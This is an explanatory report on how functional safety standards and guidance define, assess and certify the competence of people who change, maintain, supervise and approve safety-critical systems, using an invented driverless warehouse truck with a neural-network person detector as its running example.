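# Competence requirements for people who oversee safety-critical AI systems

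## The systems, the overseers and the meaning of competence

Competence requirements are rules that require people who work on a dangerous system to be able to do their tasks properly and to show that they can. They appear in safety standards, law and company procedures. They cover the people who design a control system and those who later change it, maintain it, monitor it in use or judge whether it is safe. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, lists poor management of competence among the factors that contributed to the disasters at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, and BP's refinery in Texas City.

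Competence requirements were developed for equipment whose behaviour engineers specify in advance. Some safety-related systems (systems whose failure could directly or indirectly cause injury, death or serious damage) now contain a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. There is much less agreement on who is competent to change, supervise or approve such a part, and on what evidence would show that competence.

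### Functional safety

Engineers define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Functional safety is the part of it that depends on control and protection functions working correctly. A sensor that stops a press when a hand comes near is an example, whereas a fence around the press is not, because it protects people without having to detect or do anything. The main general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and several industries have their own versions. IEC (2022), an overview of the standard, gives the example of a pressure vessel that must not burst. The safety function is to open a valve within two seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar. Designers also have to state how reliably the function must work, using a safety integrity level (SIL).

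There are four levels. A SIL 1 function cuts a risk by a factor of between 10 and 100, and each level above it multiplies both figures by ten, up to 100,000 at SIL 4. Suppose an accident would otherwise kill one person about every 10 years. A SIL 1 function with a risk reduction of 80 would make that about every 800 years, though the accident would be just as severe. For functions that must work continuously or very often, engineers count dangerous failures per hour instead. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, gives a range across the four levels from one failure per 100,000 hours to one per billion hours. Each level covers a factor of ten, so SIL 2 lies between one failure per million hours and one per 10 million hours.

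Equipment can fail dangerously in two ways. Random hardware failures come from wear, such as a relay contact burning out, and engineers can estimate how often they will happen. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design, installation, operation or change. The ILO Encyclopaedia explains that such a mistake can go unnoticed until a particular combination of inputs or environmental condition reveals it. Although a second relay helps against wear, a second copy of a faulty program does not help, because both copies fail together.

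Designers in the 1970s worried mainly about wear. According to IEC, the idea of SILs arose because systematic failures were becoming more important. A SIL therefore sets how rigorously people must develop a function as well as how rarely it may fail. IEC also cites an HSE study that sorted 34 incidents involving control systems by the stage of work where the primary cause arose. Specification accounted for 44 per cent, changes after commissioning for 20, design and implementation for 15, operation and maintenance for 15, and installation and commissioning for 6. Twenty per cent of 34 is only about seven incidents, so the exact proportions are not a reliable guide to other industries. But people do the work at every stage, which is why IEC 61508 sets requirements for their competence as well as technical requirements.

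### Learned components

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of explicit programming. The usual kind today is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. To make one that detects people in images, developers collect pictures and have someone label each one as showing a person or not. During training, a computer adjusts the parameters step by step so that the network's outputs match the labels more closely. The developers keep some pictures out of training, using some of these to help choose among settings and others to measure how well the finished network does on images it was not trained on. If they are satisfied, they deploy the network by installing a copy in the product.

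Whether a system keeps learning in operation is a design choice. With online learning, its parameters keep changing while it operates. The IET regards this as inconsistent with conventional functional safety standards, because those standards require an impact analysis and fresh verification after any change, before the system returns to service. With offline learning, the installed copy stays fixed. Developers can still collect new data and train a new version, but it reaches the product only when someone releases it.

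People can make mistakes at every one of these steps. IET points out that if all the training pictures of cars show them from the side, the network will probably fail on a car seen from the front. The guide also repeats an anecdote about software that was meant to sort pictures of fish but instead sorted them by the fingers holding the fish. Such failures are systematic and not caused by wear, so every product with the same version of the software has them.

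*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety in standardisation, found no usable information on the subject in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still in force. The catalogue entry for the forthcoming third edition (IEC, 2026) gives 13 November 2026 as the close of voting, and lists a clarification of scope on artificial intelligence and more detailed requirements on people's competence among the changes. For learned components, however, the new text mostly refers readers to other guidance.

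### The warehouse truck and its overseers

The running example is an invented driverless truck that carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. A camera on the front sends images to an onboard computer, where a neural network classifies each image by whether it shows a person in the truck's path. When the network detects a person, a controller cuts the drive and applies the brakes. The network does not change between releases. The designers have assigned the stop function SIL 2.

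That level applies to the whole chain from lens to brakes, so a badly fitted camera can stop the function from working just as a badly trained network can. A hundred trucks running day and night operate for a total of about 876,000 hours a year. At the weaker end of the SIL 2 band, such a fleet would have slightly less than one dangerous failure a year, and at the stronger end about one every eleven years. Most of these failures may hurt no one, since a person has to be in the way at the time. Assigning SIL 2 only sets a target and is not evidence that the truck meets it.

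Real vehicles of this sort have names such as automated guided vehicle and autonomous mobile robot, and ISO 3691-4 is a safety standard for them (ISO, 2023). Designers following it would use "performance levels" instead of SILs. TÜV Rheinland (2021), a German testing and certification company, describes how the standard sets these levels for functions such as braking and the detection of people. This report uses SILs for the invented truck so that readers need only one scale.

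The following people oversee the truck:

- The engineer who changes the model collects new images, retrains the network and prepares the new version for release.
- The technician who maintains the vehicle replaces and aligns cameras, services the brakes and installs the software versions that the engineer releases.
- The person who supervises the truck in operation works on the warehouse floor or at a control desk, deals with unexpected stops and takes a truck out of service when it behaves oddly.
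- The independent safety assessor comes from outside the development and operating team and judges whether the safety requirements are adequate and whether the truck meets them.
- The regulator enforces the law, and a certification body issues certificates that a product or organisation meets a standard. Their staff may see the truck only briefly, or see only documents about it.

The warehouse company has its own duties, since it chooses most of the people who deal with the truck from day to day. A US standard on these duties came out only recently. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reported in September on the standard, which covers what users of industrial mobile robots must do in daily operation.

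### Being responsible for a task and being able to do it

Assigning a person to each of these tasks is easy, but it doesn't show that the person can do it. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to distinguish being assigned a task from being able to do it. Its diagrams of AI-based safety-critical systems are built around statements of the form "Actor(A) is responsible for Occurrence(O)", where an occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. Other links show, for instance, who uses a resource or who is subordinate to whom. "Responsible" can have any of four senses, which go back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Role responsibility means the tasks and duties that come with a position. Causal responsibility means being a cause of what happened. Legal responsibility means liability to pay compensation, obey a court order or face punishment. Moral responsibility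 concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise.

Suppose the technician refits a camera at a slight tilt and the truck hits somebody. The technician had role responsibility for the alignment. The tilt and the network's failure to detect the person in the tilted image were both causes of the accident, though nobody can sensibly blame or punish a network. The employer may be liable without having caused anything directly. Whether the technician deserves blame depends partly on whether anyone had explained how exact the alignment has to be.

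To find weak points in a diagram, reviewers use a set of prompts to check whether a task is missing, late, duplicated or only partly done, and whether one actor has too many tasks. The prompt "misassigned" covers an actor who has a clear role but lacks the training to perform it.

Ryan and colleagues apply the method to a fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division struck a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and lost the information about the pedestrian's path each time, so the warning to the safety driver came late. The safety driver, who was trained to take over in an emergency, was distracted. Uber had deactivated an automated braking system and had done little to monitor the driver's attention. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors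 said that the company was not criminally liable. The arrangement relied on one trained person watching for hazards over long periods, and the company underestimated how much attention slips when automation usually works. An operator can become what the literature calls a "liability sink", someone who absorbs the blame for outputs that they did not create and may not understand well enough.

The same team also examined its own tool for predicting complications in people with type 2 diabetes. The review found that nobody had been assigned to check the quality of the software tools used to build the predictor. It also left the clinician with much of the work of catching wrong predictions, by talking to the patient, consulting the tool's explanations and relying on clinical expertise. The researchers worry that this could overload the clinician. The evidence for the method is still thin, because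 the Tempe diagram was drawn with hindsight and the diabetes analysis has had only expert and peer review. The method is also limited because a reviewer must find out by other means what a person is able to do before marking a task as misassigned.

### Competence, qualification, training and authorisation

Competence is the demonstrated ability to do a specific task to the required standard. HSE describes it as a combination of skills, experience and knowledge, and expects people to reach the standard regularly. Competence also depends on behaviour, so a technician who knows the alignment procedure but skips it whenever the loading bay is busy is not competent to align cameras.

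Training, qualifications and authorisation are often mistaken for competence. Training is instruction and practice. A qualification is a formal award for meeting the standard of a course or examination. Authorisation is permission from an organisation or regulator for a named person to do a defined task.

Lift trucks with a driver on board show how these fit together. Under HSE's *Rider-operated lift trucks* (2013), operators go through basic training, then training for the specific job, then familiarisation at work under close supervision. The employer should then give them a written authorisation with their name, the date, the types of truck and any special conditions. HSE says that neither this training nor a vocational qualification can replace the other. Certificates of basic training are useful evidence, but the law does not require them. HSE's *Voluntary accreditation schemes for lift-truck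 training* also confirms that, contrary to common belief, there is no lift-truck licence. Training and authorisation do not guarantee competence, which HSE expects to develop with experience. It warns that someone who can operate a machine in standard situations may not be able to do so in difficult ones.

Suppose the company hires an engineer with a doctorate in computer vision to retrain the truck's network. Her doctorate is an excellent qualification, but she has had no training in the company's procedure for changing safety functions and is not authorised to release a new version. She may know how to raise the network's average accuracy without knowing whether the new version is worse at detecting people who are crouching, or how much later the brakes will come on if the network takes longer to run. Nobody has yet seen her do that part of the job, so her competence for it is unproven.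 Her manager could authorise her immediately, but that would not add to her knowledge.

The lift-truck rules also require operators to repeat some of their job training whenever the design of the truck changes, which matters for every overseer of the driverless truck. A new fork attachment is easy to see, but a new version of the network may change what the truck stops for without changing how it looks. A supervisor who learned how the truck behaved under the old version may need to learn its behavior again, and someone has to recognize that need.

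HSE's *Lift-truck training* says that supervisors of lift-truck operators do not need full operator training, but must be able to recognise unsafe practice. This is fairly straightforward with a human driver, because speeding or a badly stacked load is visible from across the aisle. Evidence about the driver is also easy to get, since an instructor can watch him move pallets during a basic course that typically lasts three to five days. A driverless truck offers much less to watch. A mistake in retraining may stay hidden until somebody kneels to pick up a dropped box, and a supervisor may go for months without an event that tests his judgement. The assessor who approves the truck may never learn whether the approval was right. The warehouse company and the regulator therefore both have to decide whom to trust with each of these tasks, and on what evidence.

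## How functional safety standards require competence

Functional safety standards let each organisation decide who is competent to do a safety task. Under IEC 61508, the organisation has to work out what competence each task needs, check its staff against that and keep evidence of the result. The standard doesn't list approved degrees or courses, and people don't need a licence from IEC to work under it. Generowicz (2013), in *How can we make better use of Competency Based Assessment in Functional Safety?*, notes that neither IEC 61508 nor its process-industry version specifies how to define or assess competence.

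Organisations therefore rely on guidance for the details. The main British guidance is *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007), which HSE issued with the IET and the British Computer Society (BCS). Companies do not have to follow it, but those that do will normally be doing enough to comply with the law.

### The competence management cycle

A competence management system is an organisation's procedure for defining, assessing, recording and renewing the competence of its staff. HSE and its partners set out 15 principles for running one. For the company that makes the warehouse truck, the main steps would be these:

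1. The company lists every task in which a mistake could stop the truck from braking for a person. The list includes rare tasks, such as recovering a truck after a collision.
2. It groups related tasks into roles and writes down the knowledge, skills, experience and behaviour that each role needs, in terms specific enough for an assessor to give a clear answer.
3. An assessor compares each person with these criteria, using evidence from the person's work.
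4. Where the person falls short, the company provides training or practice, or has somebody supervise the work in the meantime.
5. A manager authorises the person to do the tasks that the assessment covers, and no others.
6. The company records the result, its limits and the date on which it expires.
7. An assessor repeats the assessment before that date, or earlier if the job changes.

The effort companies put into managing competence should be in proportion to the risk. HSE also asks companies to consider whether they could depend less on competence. For example, a camera bracket that fits only one way removes most of the skill needed to align the camera. Human Factors 101, a website on human factors in safety, likewise warns against using competence to make up for poorly designed equipment.

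Managers should assign people only to work for which an assessor has found them competent, and HSE expects employers to empower staff to refuse any other work. For example, if a warehouse manager asks the night technician to change a setting in the stop function because no engineer is on site, the technician can refuse under this principle, even if the change would take only two minutes.

People need to be reassessed because they can lose competence without noticing. HSE describes how someone new to a task does not know what he cannot do, learns his limits through training, and then overcomes them until the work becomes a habit. Later, the technology may change or he may develop bad habits, and he is again unaware of his limits. For example, the Science and Technology Facilities Council, which runs large research laboratories in Britain, sets intervals for reassessment in its *Training and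 Competency Requirements* (2023). System owners, designers and maintenance staff have a competence review before they start the relevant work and at least every five years afterwards. Operators also need one after a major change to the system or a long period without operating it.

When somebody performs badly, the company should find out why before sending them on a course. HSE lists possible reasons including commercial pressure to cut corners, poor leadership, fatigue, illness and defective equipment. The competence management system may also be at fault, for instance if a manager gave someone work that their assessment hadn't covered. Assessors need their own competence criteria and regular assessments too.

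Suppliers' competence is harder to check because the company does not manage their staff. The company can include those staff in its own competence management system, check that the supplier has an effective system, or share the work with the supplier. In each case, the company is still responsible for being confident in the result. HSE also advises companies that outsource safety work to keep enough knowledge in-house to oversee it, which it calls "intelligent customer capability". For example, a warehouse company that buys its trucks and their maintenance from one manufacturer would still need someone who can judge whether the maintenance is done well.

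### What IEC 61508 requires

The competence requirement is in clause 6 of IEC 61508-1, on the management of functional safety. Everyone with duties under the standard must have "appropriate competence" that is "relevant to the specific duties", in the words that Generowicz quotes, and the organisation must refresh and reassess that competence. It also has to document it. The clause lists factors that an organisation must weigh when it decides what is appropriate:

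- the person's responsibilities, and how much supervision the person needs
- the possible consequences if the safety-related system fails
- the system's SIL
- the novelty of the design, the design procedures or the application
- the person's earlier experience and its relevance to the new duties and technology
- engineering and safety knowledge that suits the application and the technology
- knowledge of the law and of safety regulation
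- the relevance of the person's qualifications to the work

The organisation must specify the competence it wants more rigorously as the consequences get worse, the SIL gets higher or the design gets newer. The more competence a job demands, the more closely a person's past experience has to match it. An engineer might therefore be competent to change the truck's warning horn but not its stop function, even though both are equally easy to program.

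The relevance of someone's experience is easy to overestimate. HSE gives the example of an engineer who is competent to develop engine management software for cars but may not know how a computer-controlled suspension fails. Until she does, she is not fully competent to write suspension software, even in the same industry. By contrast, someone who can wire from a diagram in one factory can probably do it in another.

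Few people need to be competent in everything. The *Competence Guidelines* of the 61508 Association, a British industry group, stress that a person who installs a pressure transmitter must be competent to install one but need not be a functional safety expert.

#### From advice to requirement

This requirement became stronger between the 1998 and 2010 editions. Standards contain normative text, which an organisation must follow to claim compliance, and informative text, which only gives advice. IEC (1998), the first edition of IEC 61508-1, covered "Competence of persons" in an informative annex. According to Process Engineering's *A fresh approach to functional safety*, the main text made competence binding only for functional safety assessment, the formal judgement of whether a system has achieved functional safety. Under the 2010 edition, an organisation must identify everyone who carries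 out a defined activity, and all of them must be competent for their duties.

This made a practical difference for people who work on equipment after its design is finished. Hydrocarbon Engineering (2017), a trade magazine, saw no reason to relax competence checks at that stage, although this can easily happen. It described conditions on site, where several suppliers install and power up their cabinets at the same time, as "chaotic".

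IEC lists more detailed competence requirements for the third edition, and these seem to be a late addition. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of the edition's first part, does not include competence in its list of main changes. National committees had until 9 May 2025 to vote on that draft. IEC either added the requirements after the vote or left them off the list. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027, but this forecast may be out of date because the association's page still describes the 2025 draft as due in 2026.

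### Process plants, cars and railways

The process industry's standard, IEC 61511, had a broad competence requirement before the general standard, IEC 61508, did. IEC 61511 covers safety instrumented systems, which bring a chemical plant or refinery to a safe state when something goes wrong. Process Engineering observed that much of the new management text in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 was already in IEC 61511.

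Primatech's *Process Safety Competence and the IEC 61511 Standard* explains that clause 5.2.2.2 of IEC 61511-1 requires persons, departments and organisations to be competent for the activities they are accountable for. Most of the items that an organisation must address and document resemble those in IEC 61508, including the safety integrity level (SIL), the consequences of an event and knowledge of the law. The clause also covers knowledge of the particular process, the sensors, and the valves and other equipment that carry out the safety action, as well as adequate management and leadership skills for the role.

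That last item matters because accountability often lies with people who never touch the equipment. A plant manager who postpones the test of a shutdown valve has made a safety decision, and this clause requires him to understand what he is postponing. The 2016 edition put more emphasis on competence, according to *What does IEC 61511 mean by competency*, by the functional safety consultancy exida. That edition requires a procedure for managing competence, with periodic assessments and another when a new person takes over a role.

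ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, is less detailed. Part 2 requires an organisation to ensure that people who carry out safety work have sufficient skills, competence and qualifications for their responsibilities. It suggests a training and qualification programme as one way. A car manufacturer must keep evidence of how it manages competence, but decides for itself what counts as sufficient.

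The European railway software standard EN 50128 is more prescriptive. It defines named roles, including requirements manager, designer, implementer, tester, integrator, verifier and validator, and has a table for each role listing its responsibilities and key competencies. A tester, for instance, must know the subject the tests cover, be able to derive test cases from a specification, and have analytical ability and good powers of observation. The supplier must keep documented evidence that the people in these roles are competent. EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023 and keeps this arrangement of roles.

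The railway standards also restrict which roles one person may combine. Someone who designed or wrote a safety-critical software component may not act as its tester, however good she is at testing. An engineer who misread the requirement would probably repeat the mistake in the test. More competence makes this less likely, but having a second person write the test is a better safeguard.

The rail standard lists roles, and a train manufacturer must find a suitable person for each. Under IEC 61508, a manufacturer starts from its own list of activities instead. Fixed roles make it easy to notice that a tester is missing, and they let customers compare suppliers. A company's own list can fit its work better, but whoever writes it has to remember every task.

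### Supervised practitioner, practitioner and expert

The HSE guidance explains how to run a competence management system but does not contain the competence criteria. Those are in a companion document that the IET, HSE and BCS published in 1999 and revised in 2007. According to Generowicz, the companion document has 12 units on subjects such as hazard and risk analysis, software, procurement, validation, and maintenance and modification. The software unit has seven tasks, from interpreting the safety requirements to running the tests, and four attributes: knowledge of software safety standards, knowledge of the application, team working and openness.

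An assessor can place a person at one of three levels:

- A supervised practitioner knows enough about good practice to do the work without placing too great a burden on the person who checks it. Someone at this level may never have worked on a safety project before.
- A practitioner has enough knowledge and demonstrated experience to work without detailed supervision, and keeps up with developments in the field.
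- An expert understands why people do things in a certain way, knows how earlier systems have failed, and can take overall responsibility for a task. Experts can also work in novel situations.

An assessor can use the criteria to tell these levels apart. One task is to define the scope of a safety project. A supervised practitioner has to identify the main kinds of information needed and describe how to obtain them, which a person can prepare for by reading. A practitioner or expert must show, with design documents, working notes or minutes of meetings, how people have collected that information on real projects.

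The levels apply to particular work, not to a person's whole career. HSE's specimen assessment is of a fictitious John Smith, who is designing software for emergency shutdown systems in the chemical industry. His evidence comes from a car plant, where he designed a program that runs machines in a set order. The assessor accepts that he can turn requirements into a testable design, but the record describes him as an experienced software designer with "no specific expertise in shutdown system design". He might reasonably be a practitioner for sequence control and a supervised practitioner for shutdown systems.

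I&E Systems, the Australian consultancy where Generowicz works, has used the criteria since 2004, with four levels of its own. Engineers claim particular elements of competence, and an assessor examines the evidence, which must be the engineer's own work, reasonably recent, and relevant to the application and technology. For each project, the company matches every activity to the elements of competence it needs. People working under supervision may not approve documents. Generowicz reports that the criteria work well in practice but gives no figures on errors or accidents before and after the company adopted them.

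The IET published a more detailed code of practice in 2015 and a simpler framework in 2022. The 61508 Association says many people found the code daunting, and it advises companies to use the parts they need. The IET has a separate framework for independent safety assessors.

### Certificates and what they show

Engineers can obtain personal certificates in functional safety, and employers often ask for them. Generowicz compared the main schemes as they stood in 2012:

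| Certificate | What a candidate needed in 2012 |
|---|---|
| Functional Safety Engineer (TÜV Rheinland) | An engineering degree or equivalent, at least three years' experience in functional safety, and an examination after a course of typically three days |
| Functional Safety Expert (TÜV Rheinland) | An engineering qualification, at least ten years' experience, evidence of expert-level work, and a complete course and examination of the candidate's own design |
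| Certified Functional Safety Expert (CFSE) | A score of at least 80 per cent in an examination, plus experience, with a reduction for engineering graduates |
| SIS Expert (International Society of Automation) | Three certificates, each with a course of two or four days and a multiple-choice examination |

Generowicz concludes that none of these is the best measure of competence. An examination can establish whether someone understands the standards, can calculate how likely a safety function is to fail, and knows how one event can disable two supposedly independent devices. He also lists abilities that an examination cannot practicably test, including writing robust software, obtaining a complete set of requirements from a customer, leading a team, judging how far to trust a set of failure data, and assessing the effect of a change on functional safety. The last of these is central to the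 job of the engineer who modifies the truck.

The certifying bodies disagree about what their certificates show. The International Society of Automation treats its certificate as recognition of education, not as an indication of competence. The organisation behind CFSE has advertised its certificate as "the proof of competence demanded by safety standards". INERIS, a French public institute for industrial risk, issues a "Competency Certificate" after assessing a person's ability to work on one or more stages of a safety system's life. Commercial interests affect this debate. Generowicz remarks that the schemes' published comparisons of one another may not be entirely impartial. He is himself a TÜV Rheinland expert, and his company uses the IET criteria.

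One argument for certificates is that they set a common minimum. A warehouse company that hires a contractor for two weeks cannot watch her work for a year first. If she has a certificate, the company at least knows that she has studied the standard and that someone outside her firm has examined her. The TÜV Rheinland certificates also require experience, not just a few days in a classroom.

An employer's own assessment has weaknesses too. A company with a project to staff may want its engineers to pass. Generowicz acknowledges that early users of competence-based assessment struggled to write specific, objective criteria, and that a good standard should not rely too heavily on the assessor's personal judgement. An outside examination with a fixed pass mark leaves less room for such judgement.

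The minimum level of competence is more uniform under some certification schemes than others. CFSE and the International Society of Automation set fixed examinations, so everyone who holds the same certificate has passed the same test. TÜV Rheinland regards the standards as open to interpretation, so it lets course presenters write their own material and examinations, which it checks for completeness. Its certified engineers may therefore have taken quite different examinations.

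HSE treats a certificate as evidence that can reduce the work of an assessment but should not replace it. The employer should ask whether the examination came straight after the course, because it may then show only what the person remembered that week. The employer should also check whether the examination covered real experience and how closely its setting resembles the job. A certificate is therefore good evidence that someone knows the standard, but much weaker evidence that they can change a particular truck.

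### Competence and accidents

Functional safety standards require competence because people's mistakes cause systematic failures, and competent people should make fewer mistakes. Direct evidence for this is harder to find. *Out of Control*, HSE's study of 34 control-system incidents, is one of the best-known pieces. It found that the primary cause lay in the specification more often than in any other stage of work.

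Generowicz cites another count, in which at least 90 per cent of 35 major incidents between 1987 and 2012 resulted from multiple systematic failures, not just random equipment failures. His source is a 2011 conference paper, so somebody must have extended the count later. He concludes that the underlying problems tend to be managerial or organisational, whereas functional safety courses have almost exclusively taught technologists.

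HSE's figures support extending competence requirements beyond the original designers, because about 12 of the 34 incidents arose in later changes or in operation and maintenance.

Neither count measures competence, however. A wrong specification may come from an engineer who didn't know enough, or from a very good one who had too little time or whose customer left something out. HSE assigned each incident to the stage of its primary cause, which hides cases where a competent tester could have caught a designer's mistake. Investigators also have no record of the specifications that other people, competent or not, got right.

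Better evidence would compare failure rates at similar plants with and without a competence management system. Finding that engineers without a certificate had worked on two-thirds of the systems that failed would show no difference if such engineers had worked on two-thirds of all systems. Even with this comparison, companies that manage competence well probably also maintain their equipment well, and it would be difficult to separate the two effects. The case for competence requirements therefore rests more on the reasoning about systematic failures than on measured results.

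### A competence record for the stop function

A conventional version of the truck shows what a company would write down. A laser scanner replaces the camera and the neural network. The scanner measures the distance to anything in front of the truck, and a program that an engineer wrote line by line cuts the drive and applies the brakes when an object enters a fixed zone. The stop function is still SIL 2.

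The engineer's task is to change this program and prepare it for release. The most important number is the length of the zone, which must exceed the truck's stopping distance:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the truck's speed, $t$ is the delay between detection and braking, and $a$ is the rate at which the truck slows down. At 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.4 seconds and braking of 1.5 metres per second squared, the truck needs 1.35 metres to stop. A 1.5-metre zone is enough if the person is standing still.

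Suppose the warehouse wants to carry heavier pallets, which reduce the truck's braking to 1.0 metre per second squared. The stopping distance rises to about 1.73 metres. If nobody lengthens the zone, the truck will still be moving at about 0.7 metres per second when it reaches the person. A competent engineer would see that carrying heavier pallets also changes the stop function, although the customer never mentioned stopping.

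The record below covers one invented engineer and this one activity. Most of its entries follow HSE's list of what an assessment record should contain.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person and role | M. Keller, control software engineer |
| Activity | Change and test the program for the truck's stop function |
| Context | Indoor pallet trucks, laser scanner, fixed program, SIL 2 |
| Competence criteria | Calculates stopping distance for a new speed or load; identifies what else a change could affect; derives tests from the safety requirement; knows how the scanner and brakes can fail; asks for help when a request goes beyond her experience |
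| Evidence | Design notes and test results from three earlier changes; the assessor's observation of a braking test; an interview about the heavier-pallet case; a Functional Safety Engineer certificate |
| Result | Practitioner for programming and testing; supervised practitioner for impact analysis |
| Restrictions | A practitioner in impact analysis must check that part of her work; she may not approve a release |
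| Action plan | Carry out two impact analyses under supervision by April 2027 |
| Departures from the normal assessment procedure | None |
| Valid until | October 2028, or until the scanner, brakes or programming language changes |
| Assessor | T. Lind, who has no part in the project |
| Authorised by | Head of engineering, within the restrictions above |

Keller has two levels because her evidence is uneven. She wrote and tested three changes, but a colleague did the impact analysis for each, which identifies what a change could affect and what needs rechecking. In the interview she calculated the new stopping distance correctly but forgot that a longer zone would also make the truck stop for pallets at the side of a narrow aisle. Her certificate supports the entries on knowledge but has no bearing on that mistake.

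Lind can check nearly everything in this record directly. He can calculate the stopping distance himself and compare it with a measured stop on the test track. He can also read the whole program and see every condition under which the truck will brake.

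## Why testing and experience count for less with learned components

If the manufacturer again replaces the laser scanner with the camera and neural network, Lind can still watch a braking test and interview the engineer, but he can no longer read a program to find out under what conditions the truck will brake. The engineer also becomes harder to judge, because he can't check her predictions against a program.

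### What engineers rely on with conventional software

Terrier (2023), in *No Trust without regulation!*, observes that a developer can justify any value in a conventional program by tracing it to the requirement that produced it. The 1.5 metres in the scanner program, for example, came from a calculation of stopping distance, which came from the requirement not to hit anyone.

Engineers can also use established development techniques, which IEC 61508 lists in tables for each safety integrity level (SIL). Safety engineers use such tables to choose a combination of techniques that suits the SIL (Adler and Klaes, 2022, *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*). Some techniques measure how thoroughly tests exercise a program. For instance, the aviation software standard DO-178C includes a criterion for testing all the conditions that contribute to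 a decision.

Conventional software is also fairly predictable between test points. Suppose the scanner program brakes when an object is less than 1.5 metres away. An engineer can check nearly everything about that line of code with tests at 1.49 and 1.51 metres, because it treats 0.8 metres the same as 1.2. Testers call this boundary value analysis, and it works because the engineer can see where the boundary is.

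### What training removes

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) reviews 217 research papers from 2015 to 2020. It argues that a specification used to apply only to the code, but for a learned component it must also cover the data and the learning process.

The main international guidance is ISO and IEC's technical report TR 5469, published in January 2024. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to TR 5469, the choice of training data takes the place of a written specification of behaviour. To make a truck brake for a crouching person, for example, developers include pictures of crouching people in the training data and hope that the network learns the rule, rather than writing the rule themselves. If the truck then drives towards a crouching person, the engineer has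 no faulty line of code to correct.

The engineer also can't work on one risk at a time. In conventional software, designers usually keep safety measures separate so they can check each one by itself. TR 5469 warns that training data added to reduce one risk can affect the measures against others. For example, extra pictures of crouching people might make the network worse at detecting people carrying boxes.

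Measures of test coverage also lose most of their meaning. In a typical network, every picture passes through the same multiplications and additions, so a single test picture can run every line of the program. Yet testers learn almost nothing from it about how the network will handle the next picture. Testing every possible picture is impossible, because even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, can take about $10^{24{,}000}$ forms.

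The engineer also cannot assume that a network will give similar results for similar images. An attacker can make it give a completely different answer by changing an image so slightly that a person would not notice. Such changes are usually deliberate, but TR 5469 notes that hardware faults or noise in the input could also shift the output.

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, rated how well four tools that explain a network's outputs could restore engineers' ability to specify requirements, check that the design matches them, examine the inside of the software and manage the quality of the process. None of the tools fully supported any of these activities. One of them, LIME, can explain an output under specific conditions, but there are far too many conditions to examine them all this way.

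Morikawa and Matsubara also point out that a learned component can give wrong outputs even if its developers follow a reliable process perfectly. This weakens the usual reason for requiring competence, because a network can fail to detect a person even when everyone who worked on it did their job well.

Some conventional evidence is still available. Engineers can review the code that runs the network, and the brakes and controller are no harder to test than before. Developers can also check whether people labelled the training pictures correctly. But conventional evidence is lacking for the part of the system that decides whether a person is there.

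### How many hours the trucks must run

One alternative is to run the truck until its record speaks for itself. Suppose the manufacturer wants to show that the stop function has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, which is the weaker end of SIL 2. If failures happen independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. For 95 per cent confidence, the manufacturer needs a $T$ that makes this probability 5 per cent:

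$$T = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{\lambda} = \frac{2.996}{0.000001} \approx 3\text{ million hours}$$

Three million hours is about 342 years for one truck running day and night, or 125 days for a thousand trucks. The 95 per cent confidence level means that a truck that only just missed the target would have a 5 per cent chance of running that long without a dangerous failure, not that a truck that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being safe. A single dangerous failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, and the stronger end of SIL 2 would take 30 million hours even with no failures.

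Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, give a range from 3 million failure-free hours for safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to 300 million for SIL 4. The formula, however, gives 300,000 hours for SIL 1 and 3 million for SIL 2. They say that so many hours are hard to accumulate in practice and conclude that assessors must analyse the model itself.

The calculation that a manufacturer with a thousand trucks would need 125 days of testing assumes that the test hours resemble future use, that failures are independent and that the model does not change.

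#### Representative use

Most hours of driving contain nothing difficult. If the test trucks meet a crouching person once every 10,000 hours, three million hours would include only 300 such encounters. By the same statistics, 300 encounters without a miss show only that the network misses fewer than about 1 in 100 crouching people.

The next customer might have low shelves, where a truck meets a crouching person every 10 hours. If the network misses 1 in 100 of these people, the truck will have a dangerous failure every 1,000 hours, which is a thousand times the target rate. The perfect record from the other warehouses does not rule this out. Braband and Schäbe therefore require all copies of a system to operate in similar environments.

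#### Independent failures

The formula treats an hour on each truck as a separate trial, but all the trucks have the same network and therefore the same weaknesses. A thousand trucks that run from April to August never encounter anyone in a winter coat. A person who works every evening in the same badly lit corner may cause the same failure repeatedly. The manufacturer would learn more from the same number of hours spread over several years and many sites.

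Someone also has to notice the failures. If the truck fails to detect a worker but the worker steps aside in time, the log may show an hour without incident.

#### An unchanged model

If the manufacturer releases a retrained network every 90 days, a thousand trucks accumulate only 2.16 million hours on each version. Even if no dangerous failure occurs, those hours support a claim of only about 1.4 dangerous failures per million hours, which does not meet the target. The manufacturer cannot simply add the hours from earlier versions, because retraining can change how the network responds to any picture.

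#### Testing with encounters instead of hours

The manufacturer could save time by staging encounters with people instead of waiting for them to happen. If a truck meets a person in its path once every 10 hours, it can miss at most 1 in 100,000 to stay within one failure per million hours. Showing this takes about 300,000 encounters without a miss. Staging these would be much quicker than driving for 3 million hours, but they must be varied, so filming the same 50 employees 6,000 times each would not be enough.

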